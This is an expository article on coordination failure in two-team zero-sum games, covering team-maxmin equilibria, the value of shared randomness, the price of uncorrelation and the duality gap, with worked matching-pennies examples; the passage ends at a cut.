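# Coordination failure in team-versus-team games, and how opponents exploit it

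## Teams with a shared reward, and what it means to exploit one

In contests between two sides, a side often consists of several decision-makers, such as the partners at a bridge table, a football team, or two agencies guarding the same harbour. The members win or lose together, but each of them chooses alone. Every member may be doing the best they can given what their teammates are doing, while the team as a whole has a much better option that no member can reach by changing only their own choice. This is a coordination failure, and it can't happen to a side with only one player. An opponent that acts as a single player can profit from it.

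A player can pick an action outright (a pure strategy) or draw one at random with probabilities the player chooses (a mixed strategy). Each combination of actions gives every player a payoff, and players who randomise care about their average payoff. A team is a set of players who receive the same payoff in every outcome but choose their actions separately. In a two-team zero-sum game, one team's gain equals the other's loss, and either team may have only one member. Because teammates want the same outcome, coordination failures in these games come from choosing separately, not from free-riding or betrayal.

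### Why an equilibrium protects a single player

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, playing an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player at least their equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem* (Roth, 2017) gives an example in which two candidates each pick a campaign theme. The first can run on the economy or on society, and the second on morality or on tax cuts. The first candidate gets 3 for economy against morality, −1 for economy against tax cuts, −2 for society against morality and 1 for society against tax cuts. The second candidate loses whatever the first gains.

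Suppose the first candidate has to announce a mixed strategy and the second may reply to it. An even split earns the first candidate nothing on average, because the second replies with tax cuts. But running on the economy with probability 3/7 earns 1/7 on average against either reply. If the second candidate has to announce first instead, choosing morality with probability 2/7 limits the average loss to the same 1/7. So neither candidate does worse by announcing first. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that this is true of every two-player zero-sum game, a result called the minimax theorem. The first candidate's average payoff under these strategies, here 1/7, is called the value of the game.

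Every Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees its player that value. *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the two players are at an equilibrium and player 1 gets *v*. Player 2 cannot gain by switching strategies, and since player 2's gains are player 1's losses, player 1's strategy secures at least *v* against anything player 2 does. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, call this property "unbeatability" because a player who uses such a strategy and alternates between the two roles will at least tie on average.

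### Why it does not protect a team

Etessami's argument depends on player 2 being the entire opposition. When the opposition has two members, they may gain by switching together even if neither gains by switching alone.

*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a four-player game that shows this gap clearly. Each team has two members, and each member chooses 0 or 1. Team 1's payoff starts at 1. A team normally loses 2 points to the other team if its first member chooses 1, and 1 point if its second member does. The exception is that team 1's payoff is 2 when both its members choose 1 and both members of team 2 choose 0. The table gives team 1's payoff for every combination, with the first member's choice written first. Team 2's payoff is the negative of team 1's.

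| | Team 2: (0,0) | Team 2: (0,1) | Team 2: (1,0) | Team 2: (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1: (0,0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Team 1: (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Team 1: (1,0) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Team 1: (1,1) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose all four players choose 0, so team 1 gets 1. If only team 1's first member switches, team 1's payoff drops to −1, and if only its second member switches, it drops to 0. If only team 2's first member switches, team 1's payoff rises to 3, and if only team 2's second member switches, it rises to 2. No player gains by switching alone, so all-zeros is a Nash equilibrium. But if both members of team 1 switch together, the outcome is the bottom left corner, where team 1 gets 2.

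A change of strategy by several members of a team at once is a joint deviation. A team equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither team gains even by a joint deviation. The literature has several names for it: Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictitious Cross-Play*, write "global" or "team" Nash equilibrium, while Liu and colleagues write "correlated-team maxmin equilibrium". All-zeros is not a team equilibrium. It is a local equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium at which some joint deviation pays. (Xu and colleagues apply "local" to every Nash equilibrium among the individual players, global ones included. The narrower sense is more useful, because it picks out the cases where something has gone wrong.)

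Team exploitability measures how much opposing teams could gain against given strategies by responding with their best joint strategy. Xu and colleagues compute it by finding each team's best joint reply to the other's current strategy and adding the two rewards. At all-zeros, team 1's best joint reply earns 2 and team 2's best reply, which is to stay put, earns −1, so exploitability is 1. At a team equilibrium, neither team can improve, so the two rewards cancel and exploitability is zero.

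The damage can also be much larger than 1. If 100 replaces the 2 in the bottom left corner, all-zeros is still a Nash equilibrium, because no single player's switch leads to that corner, but the joint deviation now gains 99. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) shows more generally that a Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad for a team.

Equilibrium strategies can still do well in games with more than two players. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one against ten programs from a class project in three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with a four-card deck, and it finished with the highest total. But this result covers only those ten opponents in one small game, and the strategy has no guarantee against others.

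### What teammates can share

One way to get the guarantee back is to treat each team as a single player. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing each team with a coordinator that chooses for every member. A change in the coordinator's strategy is a joint deviation by the team, so a Nash equilibrium between two coordinators is a team equilibrium of the original game. In games with hidden information, however, the coordinator must choose for each member using only what that member has seen, as if it kept forgetting what the others know.

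The comparison with a coach only holds if the members can carry out whatever the coach would pick, and that depends on how they can randomise. Under independent mixing, each member randomises alone, so the probability of any joint choice is the product of the members' separate probabilities. Under shared randomness, the members all see a random signal that the opponent does not see, and use it to pick a joint plan. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) describes a team that meets in secret, writes several complete plans, seals each in its own envelope, and draws one envelope just before the game. The members could also make the draw without meeting, by using a common clock to feed the same random number generator on each side, as long as they had agreed beforehand how to read it.

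Teams in practice have one of three levels of communication. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) gives a game that separates all three. An adversary secretly picks one of several options, say three. One team member, the "spy", sees the pick but has no action that affects the score. Two other members see nothing and must each name an option. The team scores 1 if both name the adversary's pick, and 0 otherwise.

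With no communication, the two guessers do best by choosing independently and evenly at random, and both are right one time in nine. If the team can agree before play but not talk during it, the guessers can draw one option together and both name it, which succeeds one time in three. With private communication during play, the spy tells them the answer and they always win. For *m* options the three figures are 1/*m*², 1/*m* and 1. Celli and Gatti also show that more communication can't lower what a team can guarantee.

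The most a team can guarantee itself when its members randomize independently is called its team-maxmin value, after *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). The most it can guarantee with shared randomness agreed before play is its coordinated value. A team that can communicate privately during play is in effect one player, and the cases that follow are mostly about teams that can't. The team-maxmin value assumes that the members have found the best pair of separate strategies, so a team that never discussed the game may fall well short of it.

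Celli and Gatti built the guessing game to make the gaps large. In the random games they used to test their algorithms, teams lost very little by going without communication. A large loss requires a particular game structure, typically one where teammates must match each other while staying unpredictable to the opponent.

The minimax theorem also breaks down when teammates mix independently. Carminati and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the strategy set. The theorem needs the average of any two available strategies to be available too, and independent strategies don't have this property. Two teammates acting separately can both choose 0 or both choose 1, but they can't do each half the time, because their separate random choices will sometimes differ. As a result, it can matter who commits first. In matching pennies with a team of two against one opponent, the team can secure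 1/4 if it commits first, but gets 1/2 if the opponent does.

The game of Liu and colleagues shows the same gap, though they use it only for the joint deviation. If team 1 has a shared signal, its members can both play 0 with probability 3/4 and both play 1 with probability 1/4. Team 1 then averages 1.25 against (0,0) and (0,1), and more against team 2's other choices. If the members randomise separately at the same odds, they both choose 1 only one time in sixteen and mismatch three times in eight, and their average against (0,0) falls to 0.5.

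No other choice of independent probabilities guarantees team 1 an average above 1. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities with which its first and second members choose 1, and let *s* = 2*x* + *y* be the points they expect to give away. Against (0,1) team 1 averages 2 − *s*, which exceeds 1 only if *s* < 1. Against (0,0) it averages 1 − *s* + 4*xy*, which exceeds 1 only if 4*xy* > *s*. But 4*xy* is at most *s*²/2, which never exceeds *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, so the two conditions can't both hold. The team-maxmin value is therefore 1, and the coordinated value is 1.25.

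Team 2 can hold team 1 to 1.25 without any signal if its first member always plays 0 and its second plays 1 a quarter of the time. But when team 1 stays at zero, team 2 loses an extra 0.25 on average by doing this, so at the all-zeros equilibrium no member of team 2 has a reason to play this way. If team 2 stays at zero, team 1 can get 2 by deviating together.

### Two ways for a team to fail

A team can lose because its members cannot randomise together. It can also lose because it is stuck at a local equilibrium, where a better joint choice exists but no member can profitably move towards it alone. These failures differ in their remedy, but they overlap. In the game of Liu and colleagues, every Nash equilibrium among separately randomising players is local, because a team equilibrium there requires team 1 to use a shared signal.

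Suppose two teammates score 5 if both go left, 10 if both go right and 0 if they split, whatever the opponent does. If both habitually go left, they can fix the problem permanently by agreeing once to go right, and they lose nothing if the opponent learns of the plan. A fixed plan gives no such lasting help to a team whose problem is that it cannot randomise together. For example, when team 1 switches to (1,1), it gets 2 only while team 2 stays at (0,0). Once team 2's second member switches to 1, team 1 gets −1, which is less than it started with. To avoid this, team 1 needs a new shared signal that the opponent can't see each time it plays.

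Learning doesn't reliably get teams out of either problem. Self-play trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by having it play against copies of itself. It can settle at a local equilibrium because each learner treats its teammates as part of the environment and looks only for improvements it can make alone. Computing an equilibrium directly is also hard. Linear programming quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) that the problem is PPAD-complete with two players on each side. That makes it as hard as finding an equilibrium in games with no zero-sum structure, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Even if a team found a Nash equilibrium, it might be only a local one.

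## Two players against one in matching pennies

In ordinary matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. One wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they differ. In the three-player version, two teammates and an opponent each turn a penny. The team gets 1 if all three pennies match and 0 otherwise, and the opponent loses whatever the team gets.

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
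|---|---|---|
| Both teammates play heads | 1 | 0 |
| Both teammates play tails | 0 | 1 |
| The teammates differ | 0 | 0 |

The teammates have to agree without letting the opponent guess what they agreed on. A player who randomises alone is as hard for a teammate to predict as for the opponent.

### What the team can guarantee

Suppose the teammates mix independently, the first playing heads with probability *x* and the second with probability *y*. The team wins with probability *xy* if the opponent plays heads and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) if the opponent plays tails. An opponent who knows *x* and *y* picks whichever side gives the team less, so the team's guarantee is the smaller of the two probabilities.

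Their product is *x*(1 − *x*) times *y*(1 − *y*). Each factor is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the two numbers can't both be above 1/4. The team therefore can't guarantee more than 1/4. It guarantees exactly 1/4 when both members toss fair coins, so this is the team-maxmin value.

If the teammates have a fair coin that only they can see, they can both copy it. Their pennies then always match each other, and they match the opponent's half the time whatever the opponent does. The team can't guarantee more, because against an opponent who tosses their own fair coin, all three pennies match at most half the time. The coordinated value is therefore 1/2.

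With an imperfect shared signal, the team's value lies between the values for no signal and a perfect one. If each teammate has a private fair coin and the two coins agree with probability *r*, the team guarantees *r*/2. For example, it guarantees 0.45 if the coins agree nine times in ten.

Larger teams can also share randomness among only some members. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) adds a third teammate to the game. The team then guarantees 1/8 if all three mix independently, 1/4 if two of them share a secret signal, and 1/2 if all three do. The paper also covers the case where each pair shares a random number between 0 and 1 (a "die") that the third member can't see, so each member sees two of the three numbers.

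The best strategy is for each member to play heads if both visible numbers are at least some threshold *a*, and tails otherwise. All three play heads when all three numbers reach the threshold, which has probability (1 − *a*)³. All three play tails when at least two numbers are below it, which has probability 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³. The two probabilities are equal when *a* is about 0.347, and the team then guarantees about 0.278. That is slightly more than the team gets using only one of the numbers, and far less than it would get with a single signal that everyone could see.

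### Why the signal has to be secret

If the opponent sees the coin before choosing, a team that copies it gets 0, because the opponent plays the other side. The team does better by ignoring the coin and mixing independently, which still guarantees 1/4.

The team gains nothing from a coin that the opponent can see, however it uses the coin. Once the coin has landed, the opponent knows the result, and the only uncertainty left comes from the members' separate randomising. Brice and colleagues give a general version of this argument for a public die. The team can pick the result after which it does best and always play as if the die had landed that way, which does at least as well as watching the die.

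The coin can still help the team if it leaks only some of the time. If the opponent sees it with probability *q*, a team that copies it wins with probability (1 − *q*)/2, which is more than 1/4 when *q* is below 1/2.

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, point out that repeating the game doesn't help the team if the opponent remembers every round. The teammates could try to use earlier play as a shared signal, for example by both repeating whatever the first member played last time, but the opponent saw that move too. Given the full history, the teammates' next moves are independent from the opponent's point of view, so the opponent can hold the team to 1/4 in every round.

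The situation changes if the opponent forgets. Suppose each teammate remembers the last *k* rounds and the opponent remembers the last *m*. Bavly and Peretz describe an earlier construction in which the teammates play a sequence of matched choices that repeats every 2*k* rounds. An opponent who remembers fewer than 2*k* rounds never sees the repeat, so the choices look like fresh tosses of a shared coin. The opponent can counter this by using their own moves to record rounds they would otherwise forget. Bavly and Peretz prove that the amount of hidden information the teammates can share per round is at most proportional to *k*/*m*. If the opponent's memory is much longer than the teammates', the team falls back to roughly 1/4.

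Teammates can also exploit an opponent's limited computing power. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) studies repeated games in which several players must coordinate secretly to punish another. They have no private channel, so they use their moves as a code and exchange a random seed with public-key encryption, in full view of the player they are punishing. Each then feeds the seed into the same pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the seed, and uses the outputs as the shared coin.

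This is consistent with the result about an opponent with perfect memory. The public moves determine the seed, so an opponent with unlimited computing power could work it out and hold the team to 1/4. The method works only if the opponent can't break the encryption in a reasonable time. The team also uses up some rounds sending the encrypted message, with moves that are not chosen to win.

### If the opponent commits first

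In the calculations above, the opponent sees the team's probabilities before choosing. Now suppose the opponent must first announce a probability *z* of playing heads, and the teammates reply. They can both play the more likely side, which wins with probability *z* or 1 − *z*, whichever is larger. This is at least 1/2, and the opponent can hold them to exactly 1/2 by tossing a fair coin.

A team that mixes independently gets 1/4 if it commits first and 1/2 if the opponent does. The minimax theorem rules out such a gap between two single players. Here the gap appears because a team that moves second doesn't need to be unpredictable. Its members only have to choose the same side, which they can do with a rule such as "both play the opponent's likelier side, and heads if there is a tie". A secret shared coin removes the gap, since the team then gets 1/2 in either order. When both sides are teams,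 each can do worse by committing first.

### The best equilibrium for the team

Usually all three players choose at once. If each tosses a fair coin, the team's expected payoff is 1/4. This is a Nash equilibrium because, whichever side a teammate plays, the other two pennies both match it a quarter of the time, and the opponent does equally well with heads and tails.

Von Stengel and Koller proved in 1997 that, in any finite game between a team and one opponent, every strategy that guarantees the team its team-maxmin value is part of some Nash equilibrium, which they call a team-maxmin equilibrium. They also proved that no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team.

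*On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) gives a short argument for the second claim. In any Nash equilibrium, the opponent does as much harm as possible given the team's strategy, so the team's payoff is exactly what its strategy guarantees. By definition, no independent strategy guarantees more than the team-maxmin value.

The first claim takes more work, because the opponent's harmful reply might leave one of the teammates wanting to switch. Iimura's proof, which follows the original closely, goes roughly as follows:

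1. Fix the team's best independent strategy. Imagine a side game in which the team picks one alternative strategy for each member, and chance then selects a single member to use theirs while the others stay put.
2. This side game is effectively between two players, and the ordinary minimax theorem applies to it.
3. Suppose the team could guarantee more in the side game than in the real one. Then in the real game, each member could switch to their alternative with some tiny probability. Two members would almost never switch at the same time, so the real game would behave like the side game whenever anyone switched. The team's guarantee would rise, which is impossible because it was already the best available.
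4. So the opponent has a strategy that holds the team to its team-maxmin value in the side game. Against that strategy, no single member gains by switching, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires.

In matching pennies, the opponent's strategy in step 4 is the fair coin. If both teammates toss fair coins, every strategy of the opponent gives the team 1/4, so the opponent has no reason to prefer the fair coin. But if the opponent played heads more than half the time, either teammate could raise the team's payoff above 1/4 by always playing heads, so the strategies would no longer be an equilibrium. Iimura also extends the result to games with infinitely many strategies, such as those in which firms choose prices.

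In this best equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone, but the teammates could gain by switching together. Against an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability, they would get 1/2 if both switched to heads. If they kept playing heads, the opponent would switch to tails and they would get 0. The theorem therefore identifies the best outcome for a team whose members can plan together beforehand but have no shared signal to act on.

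Finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is much harder than finding an ordinary maxmin strategy for one player. The equilibrium probabilities can be irrational when all the payoffs are whole numbers. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, give an example that amounts to matching pennies with a payoff of 2 for three tails. The best independent strategy is for each teammate to play heads with probability 2 − √2, about 0.59, which guarantees the team an expected payoff of 6 − 4√2, about 0.34. A linear program built directly from whole-number payoffs has a rational optimal value, so it can't give the value of this game.

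It is easier to find some Nash equilibrium, at least approximately. When a team faces a single opponent, an algorithm can do this in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required, according to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025). But the equilibrium it finds may be far worse for the team than the best one.

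### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues use a ratio called the price of uncorrelation to measure what a team loses when its members mix independently. The ratio is the coordinated value divided by the team-maxmin value, and in matching pennies it is 2. They first rescale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, because adding a constant to every payoff would otherwise change the ratio. In the four-player game of Liu and colleagues, for instance, payoffs run from −1 to 4, and team 1 has a coordinated value of 1.25 and a team-maxmin value of 1. Rescaling changes these values to 0.45 and 0.4, which lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 1.125.

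They prove that with *n* players, counting the opponent, and *m* actions each, the ratio is at most *m*ⁿ⁻². The proof turns any coordinated plan into independent strategies. One member plays each action as often as they would under the plan. Every other member chooses with equal probability among the actions they ever play under the plan.

If the plan uses a joint choice with probability *p*, the first member plays their part of it with probability at least *p*, and each of the other *n* − 2 members plays theirs with probability at least 1/*m*. The team therefore makes that joint choice with probability at least *p*/*m*ⁿ⁻². Since no payoff is negative, accidental combinations can't hurt, so the team keeps at least 1/*m*ⁿ⁻² of its coordinated value.

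Matching pennies reaches this limit exactly, as do larger matching games such as Celli and Gatti's guessing game without its spy. With *n* − 1 teammates and *m* options, the team gets 1/*m* if the teammates share randomness and 1/*m*ⁿ⁻¹ if they randomize independently.

| Teammates | Options | Independent mixing | Shared randomness | Price of uncorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
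| 3 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/36 | 1/6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/1296 | 1/6 | 216 |

The loss grows with the number of options and much faster with the number of teammates. Basilico and colleagues note that *m* in the bound can be replaced by the number of actions the coordinated plan uses. If the best plan always makes the same joint choice, the members lose nothing by acting separately, since each can play their part alone.

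### Much worse equilibria

The price of uncorrelation applies when the teammates have found their best independent strategies. If they haven't, they can do much worse. Suppose both teammates play tails and the opponent plays heads, so the team gets 0. If one teammate switches to heads, the other's penny is still tails, and the team still gets 0. The opponent already has the best possible result, so nobody gains by switching alone, and this is a Nash equilibrium.

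The team gets 1/4 in its best Nash equilibrium and 0 in this one, so the ratio of the two payoffs is infinite. Basilico and colleagues use this example to prove that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium, even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of only 0 or 1.

The opponent can profit from the bad equilibrium simply by continuing to play heads. If the teammates agreed to switch to heads together, they would gain only until the opponent noticed. If they agree to toss a coin each, they get 1/4 on average, whatever the opponent plays. If they both follow a single coin toss that the opponent can't see, the average rises to 1/2.

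Algorithms can get stuck in the same place. Basilico and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly improves one member's strategy while holding the others fixed. If it starts with both teammates always playing tails, the team's guarantee stays at 0, because whatever one member switches to, the opponent can play heads and the other member's penny won't match. Starting from even mixing avoids this trap, but with two teammates it can still leave the team with as little as 1/*m* of its best guarantee. When they restarted the method from many different points, it came very close to the best solutions they had for three-player random games.

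### How large the loss usually is

Basilico and colleagues also measured the price of uncorrelation in randomly generated games with three to five players, using 100 games for each combination of player count and action count. The three-player games had up to 150 actions per player. They computed the coordinated value exactly, but for the team-maxmin value they used the best strategy a global optimisation program could find, so their ratios are upper bounds on the true loss.

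With three players, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, while the theoretical limit at 150 actions is 150. The average ratio rose with the number of players but stayed close to 1 even with five.

This is encouraging for teams in games that resemble the random ones, but random payoffs make a large loss almost impossible. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are many actions, two teammates who each choose evenly at random will average about 1/2 whatever the opponent does. No team can get more than 1, so the ratio can't be much above 2, however large the theoretical limit is. In matching pennies, by contrast, every mismatch gives the team nothing, and in larger matching games most joint choices are mismatches.

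Celli and Gatti found small losses in their random games with several stages, which fits this pattern. In three-player games with about 2,000 possible endings, private communication during play could in theory improve on an agreement made beforehand by a factor of more than 45, but the average factor was less than 2. Losses were larger when players could see less of what had already happened. Celli and Gatti suggest that losses may be largest when everyone moves at once, as in matching pennies.

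Basilico and colleagues ran smaller tests on four standard types of three-player game, with 20 games for each setting. The trend was the same as in the random games for dispersion games, minimum-effort games and the traveller's dilemma, in which players claim compensation and the lowest claim sets the payment. In Bertrand oligopoly, where firms set prices and customers go to the cheapest, the ratio instead kept growing as the players had more prices to choose from.

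Part of that growth could come from the optimisation program, because the ratio also looks larger when the program finds a poor independent strategy. In the traveller's dilemma, the program often couldn't verify that its answer was near the best. The team-maxmin value is therefore hard to compute in those games, but that doesn't mean the team loses a lot by acting independently.

How much a team loses by acting independently also depends on whether it gets another try. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots trying to get one of them through a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the opponent scans one of them. If exactly one robot crosses and the opponent scans the other, the team wins. If the opponent scans the only robot that crosses, or if both robots hide, the team tries again.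 If both cross, they jam in the door and break, and the team loses for good.

With only one attempt, this game is equivalent to matching pennies. If heads means crossing for robot 1, hiding for robot 2 and scanning robot 2 for the opponent, the team wins exactly when all three choices match. Without a shared signal, the robots can guarantee a win probability of only 1/4.

With unlimited attempts, the robots can get as close to certain success as they like by each crossing with a small probability *e* in every round. Whichever robot the opponent scans, the team wins that round with probability *e*(1 − *e*), breaks with probability *e*², and otherwise tries again. Its chance of eventually winning is therefore 1 − *e*, or 99% if *e* is 1%.

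At those odds the robots need 100 rounds on average, because each round has only a one in a hundred chance of ending the game. If they shared a secret coin, they could send exactly one robot each round, never jam, and get through in two rounds on average.

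## Two teams in matching pennies: the cost of committing first

The opponent in three-player matching pennies is a single player, who can always carry out the reply they want. In *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, Schulman and Vazirani (2019) describe a game in which an opposing team is just as dangerous, despite its own trouble acting together, as long as it commits to its strategy last.

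Each team has *k* members, and every player picks heads or tails. A team is unanimous if all its members pick the same side, and divided otherwise. Two unanimous teams play ordinary matching pennies, in which team 1 wins if the sides match and team 2 wins if they differ. A unanimous team beats a divided one, and two divided teams tie. The table gives team 1's payoff, and team 2's payoff is the negative of that.

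| | Team 2: all heads | Team 2: all tails | Team 2: divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1: all heads | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Team 1: all tails | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Team 1: divided | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Schulman and Vazirani were thinking of firms and species. Economists have long held that the difficulty of coordinating people helps limit how large a firm can grow. A species can be treated as a team whose players are its genes, with each gene's variants as that player's options. In the weak selection model of evolution, the variants' frequencies are independent across genes, so the genes can only mix independently. Competition between firms or species need not be zero-sum, but the zero-sum case is the simplest and often a fair approximation.

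### What the first team loses

Suppose team 1 has to fix its members' probabilities of playing heads first, and team 2 learns them before choosing but doesn't see how the random draws come out. The chance that team 1 is unanimous on heads is the product of its members' probabilities of heads, and likewise for tails.

As in the three-player game, each member contributes a factor of at most 1/4 to the product of these two chances, so they can't both exceed 2⁻ᵏ. Team 2 finds the side on which team 1 is less likely to agree, and all its members pick that side. They win unless everyone on team 1 picks it too, which happens with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Their average payoff is therefore at least 1 − 2 × 2⁻ᵏ = 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ.

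Team 1 can hold team 2 to exactly this figure by having each member toss a fair coin. Team 2 then does equally well with all heads or all tails, and worse if its members split, because a split team never wins.

| Members per team | Chance that team 1 wins | Team 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.9375 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 0.998 |

Team 2's members have no shared signal either, but a team that replies last can coordinate using only a rule agreed in advance, as in the three-player game. If team 2 commits first instead, team 1 can exploit it in the same way and by the same amount.

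A secret shared coin removes the cost of committing first. If all the members of team 1 follow the coin, they win half the time against a unanimous team and always against a divided one, so they average at least 0. Team 2 can secure 0 in the same way, so the coordinated value is 0 for both teams, whoever commits first.

### The defensive gap and the duality gap

Schulman and Vazirani use a team's defensive gap to measure how much it loses when its members randomize independently. The defensive gap is the team's coordinated value minus its team-maxmin value, divided by the size of the largest payoff in the game so that games with different stakes are comparable. The duality gap, scaled the same way, is what a team gets by committing last minus what it gets by committing first.

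The duality gap is the sum of the two teams' defensive gaps. If both teams had shared randomness, the minimax theorem would apply, and the game would have the same value whichever team committed first. Without it, the team that commits first falls short of that value by its own defensive gap, and the other team gains the same amount. In the matching-pennies game each defensive gap is 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ, so the duality gap is 2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ). Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so no game can have a duality gap above 2.

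The two teams' defensive gaps can be very different. In the four-player game of Liu and colleagues, team 1 has a coordinated value of 1.25 and a team-maxmin value of 1, and the largest payoff is 4, so its defensive gap is (1.25 − 1)/4 = 0.0625. Team 2 can hold team 1 to 1.25 without any signal, so team 2's defensive gap is 0. A one-player side always has a defensive gap of 0, so the whole duality gap then comes from the other side.

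The duality gap also matters when both teams choose simultaneously. If the members of each team mix independently, team 2's best joint reply to any strategies team 1 uses earns at least as much as team 2 could get by committing last. The same is true with the teams reversed. Adding the two bounds gives a team exploitability of at least the duality gap (measured in the game's own payoffs, before dividing by the largest). So if the gap is positive, every Nash equilibrium between independently mixing players is only local, meaning that at least one team could gain if its members changed strategies together.

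In matching pennies, all players tossing fair coins is such an equilibrium. The game and the other players' coins are symmetric between heads and tails, so both are equally good for each player, and each team averages 0. But if the members of team 2 agreed to play heads, they would average 0.5 in teams of two and 0.9375 in teams of five. Team 1 could gain as much by coordinating. Adding the two gains gives an exploitability of 1 in the smaller game and 1.875 in the larger, which equals the duality gap. Neither team could keep such a gain for long. If team 2 always played heads, for example, team 1 could also play all heads and win every time. Players learning a related game keep responding to one another in much this way.

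### How large the gap can be

Schulman and Vazirani prove that the largest duality gap in any game between teams of *k* members with two options each is 2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ), which matching pennies attains. When each member has *m* > 2 options, the gap is at most 2(1 − *m*¹⁻ᵏ), and some games have a gap of at least 2(1 − *m*^(−(1−ε)*k*)), where ε shrinks towards 0 as the teams grow. These two bounds show how fast the maximum approaches 2 as *k* increases.

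It also limits each team separately. If a team's coordinated value is *v* on the scale from −1 to 1, its defensive gap is at most (1 + *v*)(1 − *m*¹⁻ᵏ). Here 1 + *v* is the distance from the team's coordinated value to the worst possible payoff, so a team that would lose badly even with a shared signal has little more to lose without one. The size of the opposing team doesn't appear in the formula. When a team of five plays matching pennies against a team of two, the defensive gap is 0.9375 for the team of five and 0.5 for the team of two.

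#### Turning a joint plan into separate strategies

To prove the upper limit, Schulman and Vazirani take the team's best coordinated plan and look for independent strategies that imitate it. The obvious method is for each member to play each option as often as they would under the plan. In matching pennies this gives the fair coins, which are the best the team can do without coordinating, but in other games it can lose almost everything the plan achieved.

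Suppose the plan has two teammates both play 1 one time in 100 and both play 0 otherwise. Against one of the opponent's replies, the team wins only if both play 1, so the plan wins one time in 100. If each teammate separately plays 1 one time in 100, they both play 1 only one time in 10,000. The rarer the joint move, the larger the share of these wins the team misses out on, so randomizing separately can't guarantee any fixed fraction of what the plan achieves.

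The method that works has members play their rare options more often than the plan does. The conference version of *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) gives the formula for two options. If a member plays an option with probability *x* ≤ 1/2 under the plan, they now play it with probability (2*x*)^(1/*k*)/2 and play the other option the rest of the time. In the example, each teammate plays 1 about 7% of the time instead of 1%. Both play 1 together 0.5% of the time, half as often as under the plan.

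Every joint choice keeps at least a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of its original probability. If a joint choice has probability *P* under the plan, each member must play their part of it with probability at least *P*. For *P* up to 1/2, each member's new probability is then at least (2*P*)^(1/*k*)/2, so the product over all *k* members is at least 2¹⁻ᵏ*P*. A standard inequality about averages covers joint choices with *P* above 1/2, and a similar formula works for more than two options.

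The team's separate play is therefore as good as following the plan with probability 2¹⁻ᵏ and getting the worst payoff, −1, otherwise. If the plan guarantees 0, separate play guarantees −(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ), which is exactly what the first team gets in matching pennies.

The conversion that Basilico and colleagues use keeps the same fraction. In the example, one teammate would play 1 with probability 1/100 and the other with probability 1/2, so they would again both play 1 with probability 1/200.

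#### Games that come close to the limit

In the matching-pennies game, only two joint choices are useful, and members choosing independently can reach each with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Players with more options could still use just two of them, so a game that comes close to the higher limit must also make this two-option strategy fail.

Schulman and Vazirani select a fixed number of joint choices at random from all the *mᵏ* possibilities. A team that makes one of the selected choices beats a team that doesn't. They show that when the teams are large, players who choose independently can make only a few of the selected choices much more likely than *m*⁻ᵏ, because the choices have too little in common.

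If both teams make selected choices, the winner depends on a fixed list of which choice beats which. Paul Erdős proved in 1963 that the list can be arranged so that, for any few choices, some other choice beats them all. The team that commits last plays the choice that beats all of the first team's more likely ones. The first team avoids losing only if it plays one of its less likely selected choices, which it almost never does. The proof shows that such games exist but doesn't construct one.

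### When single players swap places

Players on the two teams could also commit one at a time in a mixed order, each knowing the probabilities that earlier players chose. Schulman and Vazirani asked how much the result can change when two consecutive players from opposite teams swap places.

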